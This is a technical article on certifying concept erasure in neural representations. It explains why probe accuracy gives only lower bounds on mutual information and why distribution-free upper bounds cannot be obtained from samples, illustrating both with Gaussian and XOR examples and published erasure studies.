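# Upper bounds on mutual information for certifying concept erasure

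## Concept erasure, mutual information and what a certificate must show

Concept erasure alters a neural network's internal representations so that nobody can read a chosen property of the input from them. This property, called the concept, is usually a labelled category such as a person's gender or race. A representation is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes from its input on the way to an answer. A language model turns a paragraph into several hundred or several thousand numbers. Other software then uses these numbers, including any information they contain about the writer, for search, ranking or classification.

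*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives the example of an organisation that screens résumés and does not want a candidate's gender to affect the decision. It also mentions data distributors who want to keep sensitive attributes out of the representations they share with customers. Researchers also sometimes erase a concept to see how a model behaves without it. In all these cases, X is the input, Y is the concept and Z is the representation after erasure.

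### Gender in the vectors of short biographies

A standard test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 occupations. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used BERT, an older language model, to convert each biography into a vector. They then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. On the unaltered vectors, the probe predicted gender correctly 99.4% of the time.

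Their erasure method projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen to make the distributions of the men's and women's vectors as similar as possible. With 50 dimensions left, a newly trained probe predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a predictor that ignores the vector, but accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. A milder setting that left 150 dimensions gave 65.5% accuracy for occupation and 55.9% for gender.

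An accuracy of 54.1% does not prove that gender information is gone. Saillenfest and Lemberger write that the closer accuracy comes to chance, the better the erasure "is presumed to be". This is only a presumption because a weak probe gives only a lower bound on the leakage. An upper bound on the remaining gender information requires a measure that does not depend on any particular probe.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

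The entropy of the concept measures how uncertain someone is about Y before seeing anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A balanced binary concept has entropy log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the slightly uneven gender split in the biographies gives 0.691. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Z.

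The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) between distributions P and Q, with densities p and q, is the average of log(p(z)/q(z)) when z is drawn from P. It is never negative and equals zero only when P and Q are the same. It can be infinite, for instance when P gives positive probability to a region where Q gives none. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ.

Mutual information combines these quantities, and one can write it in three equivalent ways:

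I(Y;Z) = KL( p(y,z) ‖ p(y)p(z) )
= Σ p(y) KL( p(z|y) ‖ p(z) )
= H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

The top line compares the joint distribution of concept and representation with the one they would have if they were independent. The middle line averages how far each class's cloud of representations lies from the pooled cloud. (For two classes this is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions.) So mutual information is zero exactly when the clouds coincide, which is how *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) states the goal of erasure. The bottom line is the reduction in uncertainty. It requires only Y to be discrete, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, so it applies to continuous activations.

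Since H(Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(Y;Z) never exceeds H(Y), which is 0.693 nats for a balanced binary concept. This upper bound holds for every representation, but it is useless for certifying erasure because a representation that fully reveals the concept also satisfies it.

Mutual information does not change under a one-to-one transformation of Z. For example, dividing a coordinate by a million hides it from a probe that trains badly on tiny numbers, but in exact arithmetic Z leaks as much information as before.

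Mutual information is attractive for erasure because it satisfies the data-processing inequality. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) states that no post-processing of a variable can increase the information about another. If W is computed from Z alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;Z). Seeing W as well as Z reveals nothing more about Y, because W adds only noise unrelated to Y, and seeing both reveals at least as much as seeing W alone. An upper bound on I(Y;Z) therefore covers the output of every probe, including ones that nobody has built yet and ones that need too much compute to run.

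### From nats to accuracy and back

By the data-processing inequality, if Z holds at most 0.01 nats of information about gender, so does any decision based on Z. But as Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, the inequality alone does not limit how differently a decision rule can treat two groups, or how often a probe can be right.

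Total variation (TV) makes the connection. For two distributions it is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, which equals half the integral of |p₁(z) − p₀(z)|. Suppose the concept is balanced and a probe answers "class 1" whenever Z falls in some region A. Its accuracy is

½P₁(A) + ½(1 − P₀(A)) = ½(1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)),

and the best choice of A makes the difference P₁(A) − P₀(A) equal to TV. So the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) has the same identity in terms of the Bayes error, the error rate of the best classifier that could exist.

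What remains is to tie TV to mutual information. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that KL(P‖Q) is at least 2·TV(P,Q)². With balanced classes the pooled distribution sits halfway between the two class distributions, at a total variation of TV/2 from each. Each KL term in the middle formula for I(Y;Z) is then at least 2·(TV/2)², and averaging gives

I(Y;Z) ≥ TV²/2, or equivalently TV ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z)).

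A certified upper bound of 0.01 nats on the mutual information therefore limits the total variation distance to 0.141 and the accuracy of any probe to about 57%.

| Certified bound on I(Y;Z), in nats | Largest possible TV | Accuracy that no probe can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 57.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

Because of the square root, certifying that leakage is small requires a very small bound. Guaranteeing that no probe exceeds 51% accuracy requires a bound of 0.0002 nats, fifty times smaller than the bound for 57%. At 0.5 nats the conversion no longer rules out any accuracy, but a slightly sharper inequality, I ≥ log 2 − h(a), where a is the best accuracy and h(a) is the entropy of a coin with bias a, still rules out accuracies above about 95%.

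For fairness, the middle column limits how differently a decision can treat the two groups. Any yes-or-no decision based on Z alone corresponds to a region of representations, so the rates of yes decisions for the two groups differ by at most TV, which is 14 percentage points at 0.01 nats. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, but they bound the gap by a distance twice as large as TV, so for a balanced concept their formula would allow about 28 points at the same leakage. When one class makes up a share π of the population, the same argument gives I ≥ 2π(1 − π)·TV². The same number of nats therefore protects rare groups less, and for a minority of 10%, 0.01 nats allows a TV of about 0.24.

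An inequality also holds in the other direction: I(Y;Z) ≤ TV·H(Y) for any binary concept, balanced or not. To prove it, let t be the TV between the two class distributions, and take the smaller of the two densities at each point z. This gives the part the classes share, which has total mass 1 − t, and leaves a distinct part of mass t in each class. Z can then be generated using a coin that is independent of Y and lands heads with probability t. Z is drawn from the shared part on tails and from the distinct part of class Y on heads. This gives each class exactly its original distribution.

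Suppose an observer sees the coin as well as Z, which cannot reduce the information they have about Y. They learn nothing about Y on tails, when Z is independent of Y, and at most H(Y) on heads. Heads has probability t, so the mutual information between Y and Z is at most t·H(Y).

For a concept with more than two values, the inequality still holds if TV is the largest total variation between any two classes. This follows from a general theorem about how much a noisy channel shrinks divergences. The theorem appears in Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, and, with a proof, in Raginsky (2014), *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels*. Raginsky notes that such bounds are generally loose. For balanced binary concepts, a bound on the Bayes error in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes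 Error* (2018) reduces to the same inequality when entropies are measured in bits.

At a TV of 0.14, the two ends differ by a factor of about ten, as two schemes for releasing one symbol per person about a balanced binary concept show. The first scheme releases the true class for a random 14% of people and a blank for everyone else. The second gives everyone a class label that is right 57% of the time. The best probe scores 57% against both, and both have the same TV. The first scheme leaks 0.097 nats, which is exactly TV·H(Y), and the second leaks 0.0098 nats, which is almost exactly TV²/2.

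So accuracy alone cannot distinguish a weak hint about everyone from full exposure of a few people, while mutual information differs tenfold between the two cases. A certificate of 0.01 nats also means that a balanced binary concept could be revealed with certainty for at most 0.01/0.693, or 1.4%, of people.

### Two cases with known answers

Proposed bounds are hard to judge on real activations because the true value of I(Y;Z) is unknown. It is known for two small artificial cases, so bounds can be tested there. A proposed upper bound is invalid if it falls below the true value and of little use if it is far above it.

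In the Gaussian example, Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance and Z = Y + N, where N is standard normal noise. The two classes are bell curves of the same width centred at +1 and −1, with a good deal of overlap. After seeing Z = z, the probability that Y is +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), so a value near zero says almost nothing, while z = 2 makes +1 about 98% likely. The best probe guesses the sign of Z and is right 84% of the time, which corresponds to a TV of 0.683. For the information there is an exact formula in Guo, Shamai and Verdú, *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. At this noise level it reads

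I(Y;Z) = 1 − E[log cosh(1 − N)] ≈ 0.337 nats,

where E is the average over the noise. This is a little under half of the available 0.693. The conversions give 0.233 ≤ I ≤ 0.473, so they bracket the truth without pinning it down. Even a perfect certificate of 0.337 nats would only exclude accuracies above 91%, seven points more than any probe can reach.

In the XOR example, Z is a pair of independent random signs (S₁, S₂), each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and Y is their product. (XOR, "exclusive or", tests whether two bits differ.) The two signs together determine Y, so H(Y|Z) = 0, I(Y;Z) = 0.693 nats, TV is 1 and the best accuracy is 100%. Either sign alone gives no information about Y, since the product is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Both classes also have the same average representation, the origin. Gupta and colleagues use the same relationship as the classic case of synergy,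 in which variables are informative only in combination.

XOR also shows why the data-processing inequality requires W to come from Z *alone*. If one company released S₁ and another released S₂, each could truthfully certify zero leakage, but a customer of both would know Y with certainty. A certificate therefore has to cover everything the recipient will hold, taken jointly.

### The claim behind "the concept is gone"

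Recent erasure work often states its aim in these terms but supports it with other kinds of evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues define perfect erasure as zero mutual information, and work from analytic bounds because mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest aims for identical class distributions but acknowledges that the practical algorithm cannot guarantee them. The evidence for erasure is that probe accuracy falls to that of always guessing the larger class. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) retrain their probe from scratch every eight rounds of editing, because a new probe can find information that remains after the easiest signal is removed.

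Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closest to a guarantee. They criticize earlier nonlinear methods for leaving it unclear whether an attribute is gone or only harder to recover. Their method trains an encoder to produce Z and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from Z and the concept label. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds the vector perfectly and Z is independent of the concept in the whole population, Z contains no information about the concept and as much as possible about everything else.

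On the BERT biographies, a gender probe scores about 56% on Simai and colleagues' vectors, while occupation accuracy stays near 74%, a much better trade-off than Saillenfest and Lemberger got. But the theorem assumes independence in the population, which a sceptical user would want shown. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite samples may not achieve independence, and their evidence for it comes from probes and statistical tests of dependence.

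To say that a concept has been erased is to say that I(Y;Z) is at most some very small number, so a certificate must provide an upper bound. This bound is a number U, computed from data and stated assumptions, such that I(Y;Z) ≤ U holds either with certainty or with a stated probability such as 95%. To be useful, U must be well below H(Y), and the conversions above show how far below.

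## Why a failed probe does not show that a concept is gone

A probe's score gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but it does not show how far the true value lies above that bound.

### The lower bound and its gap

A probe takes a representation z and gives each class y a probability q(y|z). Training usually aims to make its cross-entropy small:

CE(q) = −E[log q(Y|Z)],

where the average runs over real pairs of concept and representation. Let p(y|z) be the true posterior, meaning the actual probability of class y among inputs with representation z. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

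−log q(y|z) = −log p(y|z) + log( p(y|z) / q(y|z) ).

The average of −log p(y|z) is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), and the average of the other term is a KL divergence:

CE(q) = H(Y|Z) + E[ KL( p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z) ) ].

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

H(Y) − CE(q) = I(Y;Z) − E[ KL( p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z) ) ] ≤ I(Y;Z).

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) derive in general form in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. The gap is the KL divergence from the true posterior to the probe, which equals CE(q) − H(Y|Z). Computing it therefore requires knowing H(Y|Z), which would already give the mutual information.

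The gap between a probe's lower bound and the true mutual information can be large even when the probe has the highest possible accuracy. In the Gaussian example, where the mutual information is 0.337 nats, suppose a probe uses only the sign of Z and gives the matching class a probability of 84%. Its cross-entropy is 0.438 nats, so its lower bound is 0.693 − 0.438, or about 0.256 nats. It misses almost a quarter of the information because it is equally confident whether Z is near zero or near 3. If the same probe gave its guesses a probability of 99.9%, the bound would fall to −0.40 nats, which is valid but useless because mutual information is never negative.

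*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) recommends using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The paper argues against a preference for simple probes among researchers who study what language models encode about grammar. Those researchers worry that a powerful probe learns the task itself instead of finding structure in the representation. This hardly matters for erasure, because an attacker who recovers someone's gender succeeds either way. The probe still needs testing on fresh data, because a probe that has memorised its training examples can have a loss below H(Y|Z) on them.

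Pimentel and colleagues also show that the difference between two probe estimates is off by the difference between their gaps from the true mutual information. This error can be positive or negative, so a fall in a probe's score after erasure does not measure how much information the erasure removed.

### What a linear probe misses in XOR

In the XOR example, the whole of the information can sit in the gap. A linear probe computes f = a·S₁ + b·S₂ + c and gives the class +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Its loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−Y·f)). Since Y = S₁·S₂ and the square of a sign is 1,

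Y·f = a·S₂ + b·S₁ + c·S₁·S₂,

which averages to zero over the four equally likely pairs of signs. The loss is a convex function of Y·f, so its average is at least its value at the average, which is log 2. The best linear probe reaches log 2 by setting a, b and c to zero and always answering "50%". Its lower bound is therefore log 2 − log 2 = 0 nats, and the truth is 0.693. One extra input, the product S₁·S₂, would be enough to recover everything.

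(A linear rule chosen for accuracy alone could classify three of the four pairs correctly. An accuracy of 75% proves that at least 0.131 nats remain, but standard training minimises cross-entropy and ends at the coin toss.)

The same thing can happen when a concept is visible only within subgroups. Among examples with S₁ = +1, the other sign gives Y exactly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a test for this that fits separate linear probes within each class of the task the representation is used for. On real data, low linear leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within the task classes.

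Other popular estimators of mutual information are also based on lower bounds. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE each train a neural network, called a critic, to give a high score f(y,z) to real pairs and a low score to shuffled ones. InfoNCE can never exceed log K, where K is the number of examples it compares at once, though this cap does not matter for a binary concept. NWJ has no such cap but varies a lot from sample to sample. MINE uses the lower bound E[f] − log E′[e^f], where E′ averages over shuffled pairs, but Poole and colleagues point out that its sample estimate is not a bound in either direction. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it raises the estimate, while an imperfect critic lowers it.

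### Erasing against a lower bound

Many erasure methods train an encoder to make a probe fail. This lowers the probe's bound, which equals the mutual information minus a gap, so the encoder can succeed either by removing information or by widening the gap. Suppose a representation consists of the concept Y and an unrelated random sign S. A linear probe can recover Y directly, and its bound is 0.693 nats. If the encoder replaces Y with Y·S, the representation becomes the XOR pair (Y·S, S) and the probe's bound drops to zero. But multiplying the two numbers gives Y back, so the encoder has removed no information. Lowering an upper bound avoids this problem because the mutual information can never exceed it.

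Retraining the probe at every step would close the loophole if it always found the best possible probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that training can fall far short of this in practice. They trained a network to classify tweets as happy or sad while preventing a small adversary from predicting the author's race from the network's internal vector. The race labels were proxies based on dialect, and the two groups were equally large. Without an adversary, a probe predicted race correctly from the vectors 64.5% of the time.

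After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about what it would be if the concept had been completely erased. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For a balanced concept, these accuracies imply at least 0.007 and 0.019 nats of mutual information. For three other pairs of task and attribute, the adversary was again near 50%, and new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

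New classifiers also recovered the attributes from held-out parts of the training data, so the network had not just memorised how to hide race in its training tweets. Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once cut the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Tripling the adversary's weight left the adversary's accuracy near 50% but raised the new classifier's to 60.2%, so in that run weighting the lower bound more heavily coincided with more recoverable information.

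Simai and colleagues give a newer example, in which the information provably stayed the same. They used an earlier method called MiMiC to alter the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, then trained new probes to detect toxic prompts from the altered vectors. The probes were right 71.3% of the time, about the accuracy possible from a prompt's topic alone. When they applied the inverse of MiMiC's formula to the altered vectors, new probes reached 84.9%. The inverse is a one-to-one map, which preserves mutual information, so both sets of vectors held the same information about toxicity, and the difference of almost 14 points came entirely from how easily the probes could use it.

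In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) tested mutual-information estimators as erasure objectives. They tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors by maximising I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), so that the new vectors Z would keep information about the original vectors X but lose information about gender Y. They compared four estimators with their own method, KRaM, which pushes vectors of the same gender apart while keeping the total volume the vectors occupy roughly constant.

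| Vectors | Gender-probe accuracy | Overlap of nearest neighbours with the original | Correlation with human judgements of word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| InfoNCE | 64.0% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| MINE | 76.8% | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| CLUB | 98.1% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| KNIFE | 50.2% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Random vectors would have a neighbour overlap of 0.50, so erasure with any of the four estimators destroyed most of the useful structure. Gender was still easy to predict with three of them. With the fourth, a kernel-based estimator called KNIFE, the probe could not predict gender, but little other information remained. CLUB was designed as an upper bound, but the version with a learned conditional density is not guaranteed to be one.

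These failures may have causes other than loose bounds. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues blame the difficulty of training an estimator and an eraser together. The objective also requires a good estimate of I(Z;X), which is much harder to get than one for a binary concept.

### Stronger probes after erasure

Recent work follows Elazar and Goldberg's advice to test with a separately trained classifier, and stronger classifiers have detected information that older methods failed to remove. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026) trained several nonlinear probes on each set of erased vectors and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT vectors erased with the best earlier method, that accuracy was still 8 to 12 percentage points above chance across three datasets. When they first fine-tuned BERT for the task, the gap was 12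 to 14 points.

KRaM's designers reported 54.0% accuracy for race on BERT vectors of tweets, against 50.5% for random vectors. Akbari and colleagues later tested KRaM and other earlier methods on tweets with sentiment labels, and none brought accuracy within 9 points of chance. The two studies used different class proportions, so the comparison is rough, but higher accuracy is what we would expect from better probes, since a probe gives only a lower bound on the information that remains.

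Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reduces probes to chance on these tests. It minimises a kernel-based measure of dependence whose population value is zero only when the representation and the concept are independent. But they keep erasing until their probes score close to chance, so the final score partly reflects when they stopped.

How hard researchers try to make their probes succeed varies a lot:

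- Simai and colleagues use a probe with five hidden layers of 128 units, train it three times from different starting points and keep the highest accuracy. They warn that the single-layer default in scikit-learn, a popular software library, underestimates leakage.
- Avitan and colleagues by default train a two-layer probe for at most 200 steps. Among the stages of erasure that preserve enough other information, they report the one where the probe's accuracy is closest to chance. This choice can favour a stage at which the probe happened to train badly.
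- Saillenfest and Lemberger add a measure called description length, which counts how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the vectors. It rises when a probe learns slowly, even if the vectors fully determine the labels, so it gives no upper bound on leakage either.

Saillenfest's MUtE, from September 2026, relies on the weaker kind of probe. The method uses a classifier to assign each vector to a class, then repeatedly rotates all the vectors and transforms each coordinate so that its values within each class follow a Gaussian. With a perfect classifier, all the classes would end up with the same Gaussian distribution. In practice, the classifier assigns some vectors to the wrong class, so they get the wrong transformation. Saillenfest derives a penalty for these errors, which keep the distributions from fully converging. The method limits the size of this penalty, but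 the paper does not derive a bound on I(Y;Z) from that limit.

Probe accuracy falls to chance for gender in word vectors and biographies, race in tweets, and religion in online comments. The probes are scikit-learn classifiers, and the scores are averages over five runs. The highest of the five scores would have given a tighter lower bound on the information that remains about the concept.

MUtE's fairness results suggest that some information remains. Saillenfest trained classifiers to predict occupation from the erased biography vectors and measured the demographic parity gap, which compares how often they predict each occupation for men and for women. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.572 to 0.391. Vectors independent of gender would give any classifier that used only them a gap of zero, apart from sampling noise, which is small with about 98,000 test biographies. The erased vectors therefore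 still held information about gender. An occupation classifier is also a probe, and this dependence showed up in its predictions even though it wasn't trained to predict gender. For race in tweets, the gap fell from 0.269 to 0.086.

### A bound from a discriminator's error

Some papers still claim to get an upper bound from a probe. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) erase concepts such as a celebrity's face from diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. Here Y records whether the prompt contains the concept, and Z is the image. They train the model against a discriminator, a probe that predicts Y from Z, and offer several theorems that bound the remaining information.

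These leakage theorems assume the Bayes-optimal discriminator D*, whose output is the true posterior. One theorem bounds I(Y;Z) above by log 2 − E[h(D*(Z))], where h is again the binary entropy. For a balanced concept, this bound equals the mutual information. The bound can fail with any other discriminator. For example, a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 makes the expression zero, whatever the images contain.

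The main bound on residual leakage uses the error rate e* of the same ideal discriminator:

I(Y;Z) ≤ log( 1/(1 − 2e*) ).

This bound is wrong even with the ideal discriminator D*. If D* never makes a mistake, then e* = 0 and the bound is zero, although the image fully determines the concept and the mutual information is 0.693 nats for a balanced concept. If D* can only guess, the bound is infinite, although the mutual information is zero. The proof uses Fano's inequality, H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e*), which makes log 2 − h(e*) a lower bound on the mutual information, but the proof treats it as an upper bound.

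A correct version follows from the inequality I(Y;Z) ≤ TV·H(Y). For a balanced concept TV equals 1 − 2e*, so

I(Y;Z) ≤ (1 − 2e*)·log 2.

The formula still requires e*. A trained discriminator's true error rate is at least e*, so using it instead may give a number that is too small.

Fu and colleagues try to bridge this difference with a theorem from learning theory, arguing that with enough samples, the measured error of a trained discriminator approaches e*, at a rate that depends on the capacity of its family. But the standard result they cite relates a discriminator's measured error to its own true error, or to that of the best member of its family. In the XOR example, more data does not shrink the difference between the best linear rule, which is wrong 25% of the time, and the best possible rule, which is never wrong.

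XOR is also a counterexample to the claim that erasing several concepts one by one erases them jointly. If the model's output reveals only the product of two concepts, S₁ and S₂, it is independent of each concept but shows whether they match.

The experiments still support the method in practice. After the method erased a single concept, a separate detector's accuracy on it was 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the next best method. This is good evidence that the model rarely draws the erased concept, but it comes from one detector.

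### What many strong probes can rule out

Failed probes are still some evidence that an attack would fail, because real attackers also train probes. Someone who buys a set of vectors and wants to infer gender will probably try a few standard classifiers. If twenty varied, well-trained classifiers have already failed, the buyer's will probably fail too. Testing many probes takes little effort and catches many leaks that a single probe misses. If a probe succeeds on fresh data, that is strong evidence that the concept remains.

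Suppose someone fixes twenty probes and then tests them on 10,000 new examples of a balanced concept. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sample averages, all twenty measured accuracies are within 1.9 percentage points of the true ones with 95% probability. If every probe scores 50%, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that none has a true accuracy above 51.9%. This certifies only those twenty trained probes, and does not cover a twenty-first or even the same architecture with better training. Covering a whole family of probes takes a different kind of proof.

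A probe can also miss a representation that fully reveals the concept for a few people. If a balanced binary concept is revealed for only 1% of people, the best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 50.5%, and with 10,000 examples that half-point gain is no larger than the typical sampling error.

Finally, someone who knows how the erasure works may be able to recover the concept without searching for a probe. The XOR example extends to 30 random signs whose product is Y. Any 29 of them are independent of Y, and a table of all combinations would have about a billion entries, so a probe trained without knowledge of the rule may well find nothing. Someone who knows the rule can recover Y by multiplying the signs. Testers can add this probe once they think of it, but without assumptions about the distribution, no finite sample can rule out every leak of this kind.

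## Why samples alone cannot give an upper bound

For a continuous representation, no procedure that uses only labelled samples can give a useful upper bound on I(Y;Z), even if it trains thousands of probes or has unlimited computing time.

### Perfect erasure and a lookup table

Suppose a procedure takes N samples, each pairing a representation Z with its concept label Y, and returns a number U. U is a distribution-free upper bound with 95% confidence if U ≥ I(Y;Z) with probability at least 95%, whatever distribution the samples come from. Now take the best case for erasure, where Y is a fair coin toss unrelated to Z, and suppose Z has a continuous distribution, so the same vector never comes up twice. The mutual information is zero, so a useful procedure should return a small U.

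Suppose we draw M labelled pairs from this erased distribution and list them. The lookup distribution picks one of these M pairs uniformly at random. All M vectors are different, so looking up a vector in the list gives its label. Z therefore determines Y under the lookup distribution, and I(Y;Z) equals H(Y), which differs from log 2 only because of a tiny imbalance in the labels.

Sampling N times from the lookup distribution means choosing N entries from the list with replacement. If no entry is chosen twice, the sample is N independent draws from the erased distribution, so samples from the two distributions can differ only when an entry repeats. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and both draws in a pair are the same entry with probability 1/M, so the probability of a repeat is at most N²/(2M).

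A valid procedure has to work for the lookup distribution too, where it must return at least H(Y) with probability 95% or more. Under perfect erasure it receives the same data except with probability N²/(2M), so there

P(U ≥ H(Y)) ≥ 95% − N²/(2M).

With N = 10,000 and M = 10 billion, the last term is 100 million divided by 20 billion, or 0.5%. So at least 94.5% of the time, the procedure reports that up to 0.693 nats may remain when nothing remains. The list exists only in the proof, so M can be as large as we like, which shrinks the last term towards zero. Collecting more data does not help, because with a billion samples, a list of 10²⁰ entries makes the term 0.5% again.

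The argument also works if the original distribution leaks, so U must be about H(Y) whether erasure succeeded or failed. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves the corresponding result for total variation (TV). If no single point has positive probability under both distributions, any distribution-free upper bound on their TV equals 1 with probability at least 95%. This holds for any sample size, even if the data are one-dimensional and the two distributions are identical. Hore and Barber point out that a procedure can do just as well by ignoring the data and returning 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise. Their result agrees with the one for mutual information, since TV is 1 exactly when Z determines Y.

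Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, gives the list construction for a related problem, estimating the probability that Y = 1 at a given z. After perfect erasure of a balanced concept, this probability is ½ everywhere. Even then, any distribution-free 95% confidence interval for it must have an average length of at least 0.95, out of a possible 1, however large the sample. *Are all models wrong?* (2025) calls the technique "sample–resample" and uses it in a proof with the same N²/(2M) term.

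Any finite population in which everyone has a different vector has a lookup distribution. A table of ten billion entries would be enough for everyone alive. Mutual information accounts for every attack, including one in which someone who has the original biographies and can run the encoder builds part of the table and matches released vectors against it.

### Knowing the distribution of Z does not help

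The construction can be adapted to real representations, which are continuous, whereas the lookup distribution has only M possible vectors. We divide the space of vectors into M cells of equal probability, toss a coin once for each cell, and give every vector in the cell the resulting label. Z keeps its original distribution, and Y depends only on the cell, so Z again determines Y. As long as no two vectors in the sample share a cell, their labels look like independent coin tosses. The probability that two of them share a cell is again at most N²/(2M).

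Even unlimited unlabelled vectors, which would reveal the distribution of Z completely, would not make a certificate possible. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (Wang, Janson and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a measure of dependence that equals TV when the concept is binary and balanced. Even when the feature's distribution is known, the labels are uniform and the two are independent, a valid 95% upper bound must reach the largest possible value at least 95% of the time.

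Another objection is that computers store numbers with finite precision, so Z is never truly continuous. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied a related task, giving a confidence interval for the average label at each feature value. Whether the intervals' widths can shrink to zero depends on the effective support size, the number of values that carry most of the probability. If it is well above N², a sample rarely contains the same value twice and the widths cannot shrink to zero, just as in the continuous case. If it is well below N², they can, even when most of the values never appear in the sample.

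With 10,000 samples, the threshold is about 100 million values, or about 27 bits. A vector of 50 numbers stored at 16 bits each has 800 bits. Unless the vectors cluster on a small fraction of the possible values, finite precision makes no practical difference.

### Chi-squared information and what an auditor can miss

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) shows how much information about the input X the representation Z must carry before certification fails. In the paper's setting, an organisation releases representations and wants to certify that the TV between two groups' representations is small, so that no yes-or-no decision based on them can treat the groups very differently. To estimate the TV, the organisation uses n labelled samples to train an auditor, a decision rule chosen to make the difference between the groups as large as possible. The auditor's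 error is the TV minus the difference it achieves.

Gitiaux and Rangwala measure what the encoder lets through by its chi-squared information,

I_χ²(X;Z) = E[ ( p(Z|X)/p(Z) − 1 )² ],

where the average draws X and Z independently of each other. Ordinary mutual information, also called Shannon information, averages the logarithm of the same ratio over real pairs. Squaring gives far more weight to very large ratios, which occur when an output is rare overall but certain for some input. Since I(X;Z) ≤ log(1 + I_χ²(X;Z)), finite chi-squared information implies finite Shannon information, but not the reverse.

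The difference is easiest to see for a deterministic encoder with K possible outputs. An input whose output has probability p contributes 1/p − 1 to the chi-squared information. Inputs with that output make up a share p of the total, so averaging gives

Σ p·(1/p) − 1 = K − 1.

Chi-squared information therefore depends only on the number of possible outputs, however rare they are. Shannon information for the same encoder is the entropy of the output, and very rare outputs add little to it.

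For deterministic encoders, Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that every auditor trained on n samples has an expected error of at least

(1 − 1/I_χ²)ⁿ

on some distribution of the data. They conjecture the same for encoders with random outputs. The proof makes the K outputs equally likely and gives each a label by coin toss. Z then determines Y, and the TV is 1. But the auditor's sample shows the labels of only some outputs, and for the rest it can only guess. The output of a new input is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is at least the stated bound.

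| Chi-squared information | Smallest possible worst-case error with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| 3,300 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

An error of 0.99 means that the groups' representations do not overlap at all, yet the auditor finds a difference of only about one percentage point.

A corollary covers injective encoders, which never give two different inputs the same output. With infinitely many possible inputs, some input distribution makes the chi-squared information of such an encoder infinite. The worst-case error is then as close to 1 as we like, for any n. This is a problem for many erasure methods, because a deterministic network that preserves enough detail to be useful may well keep almost all inputs distinct. MiMiC, for example, is injective on the vectors it alters.

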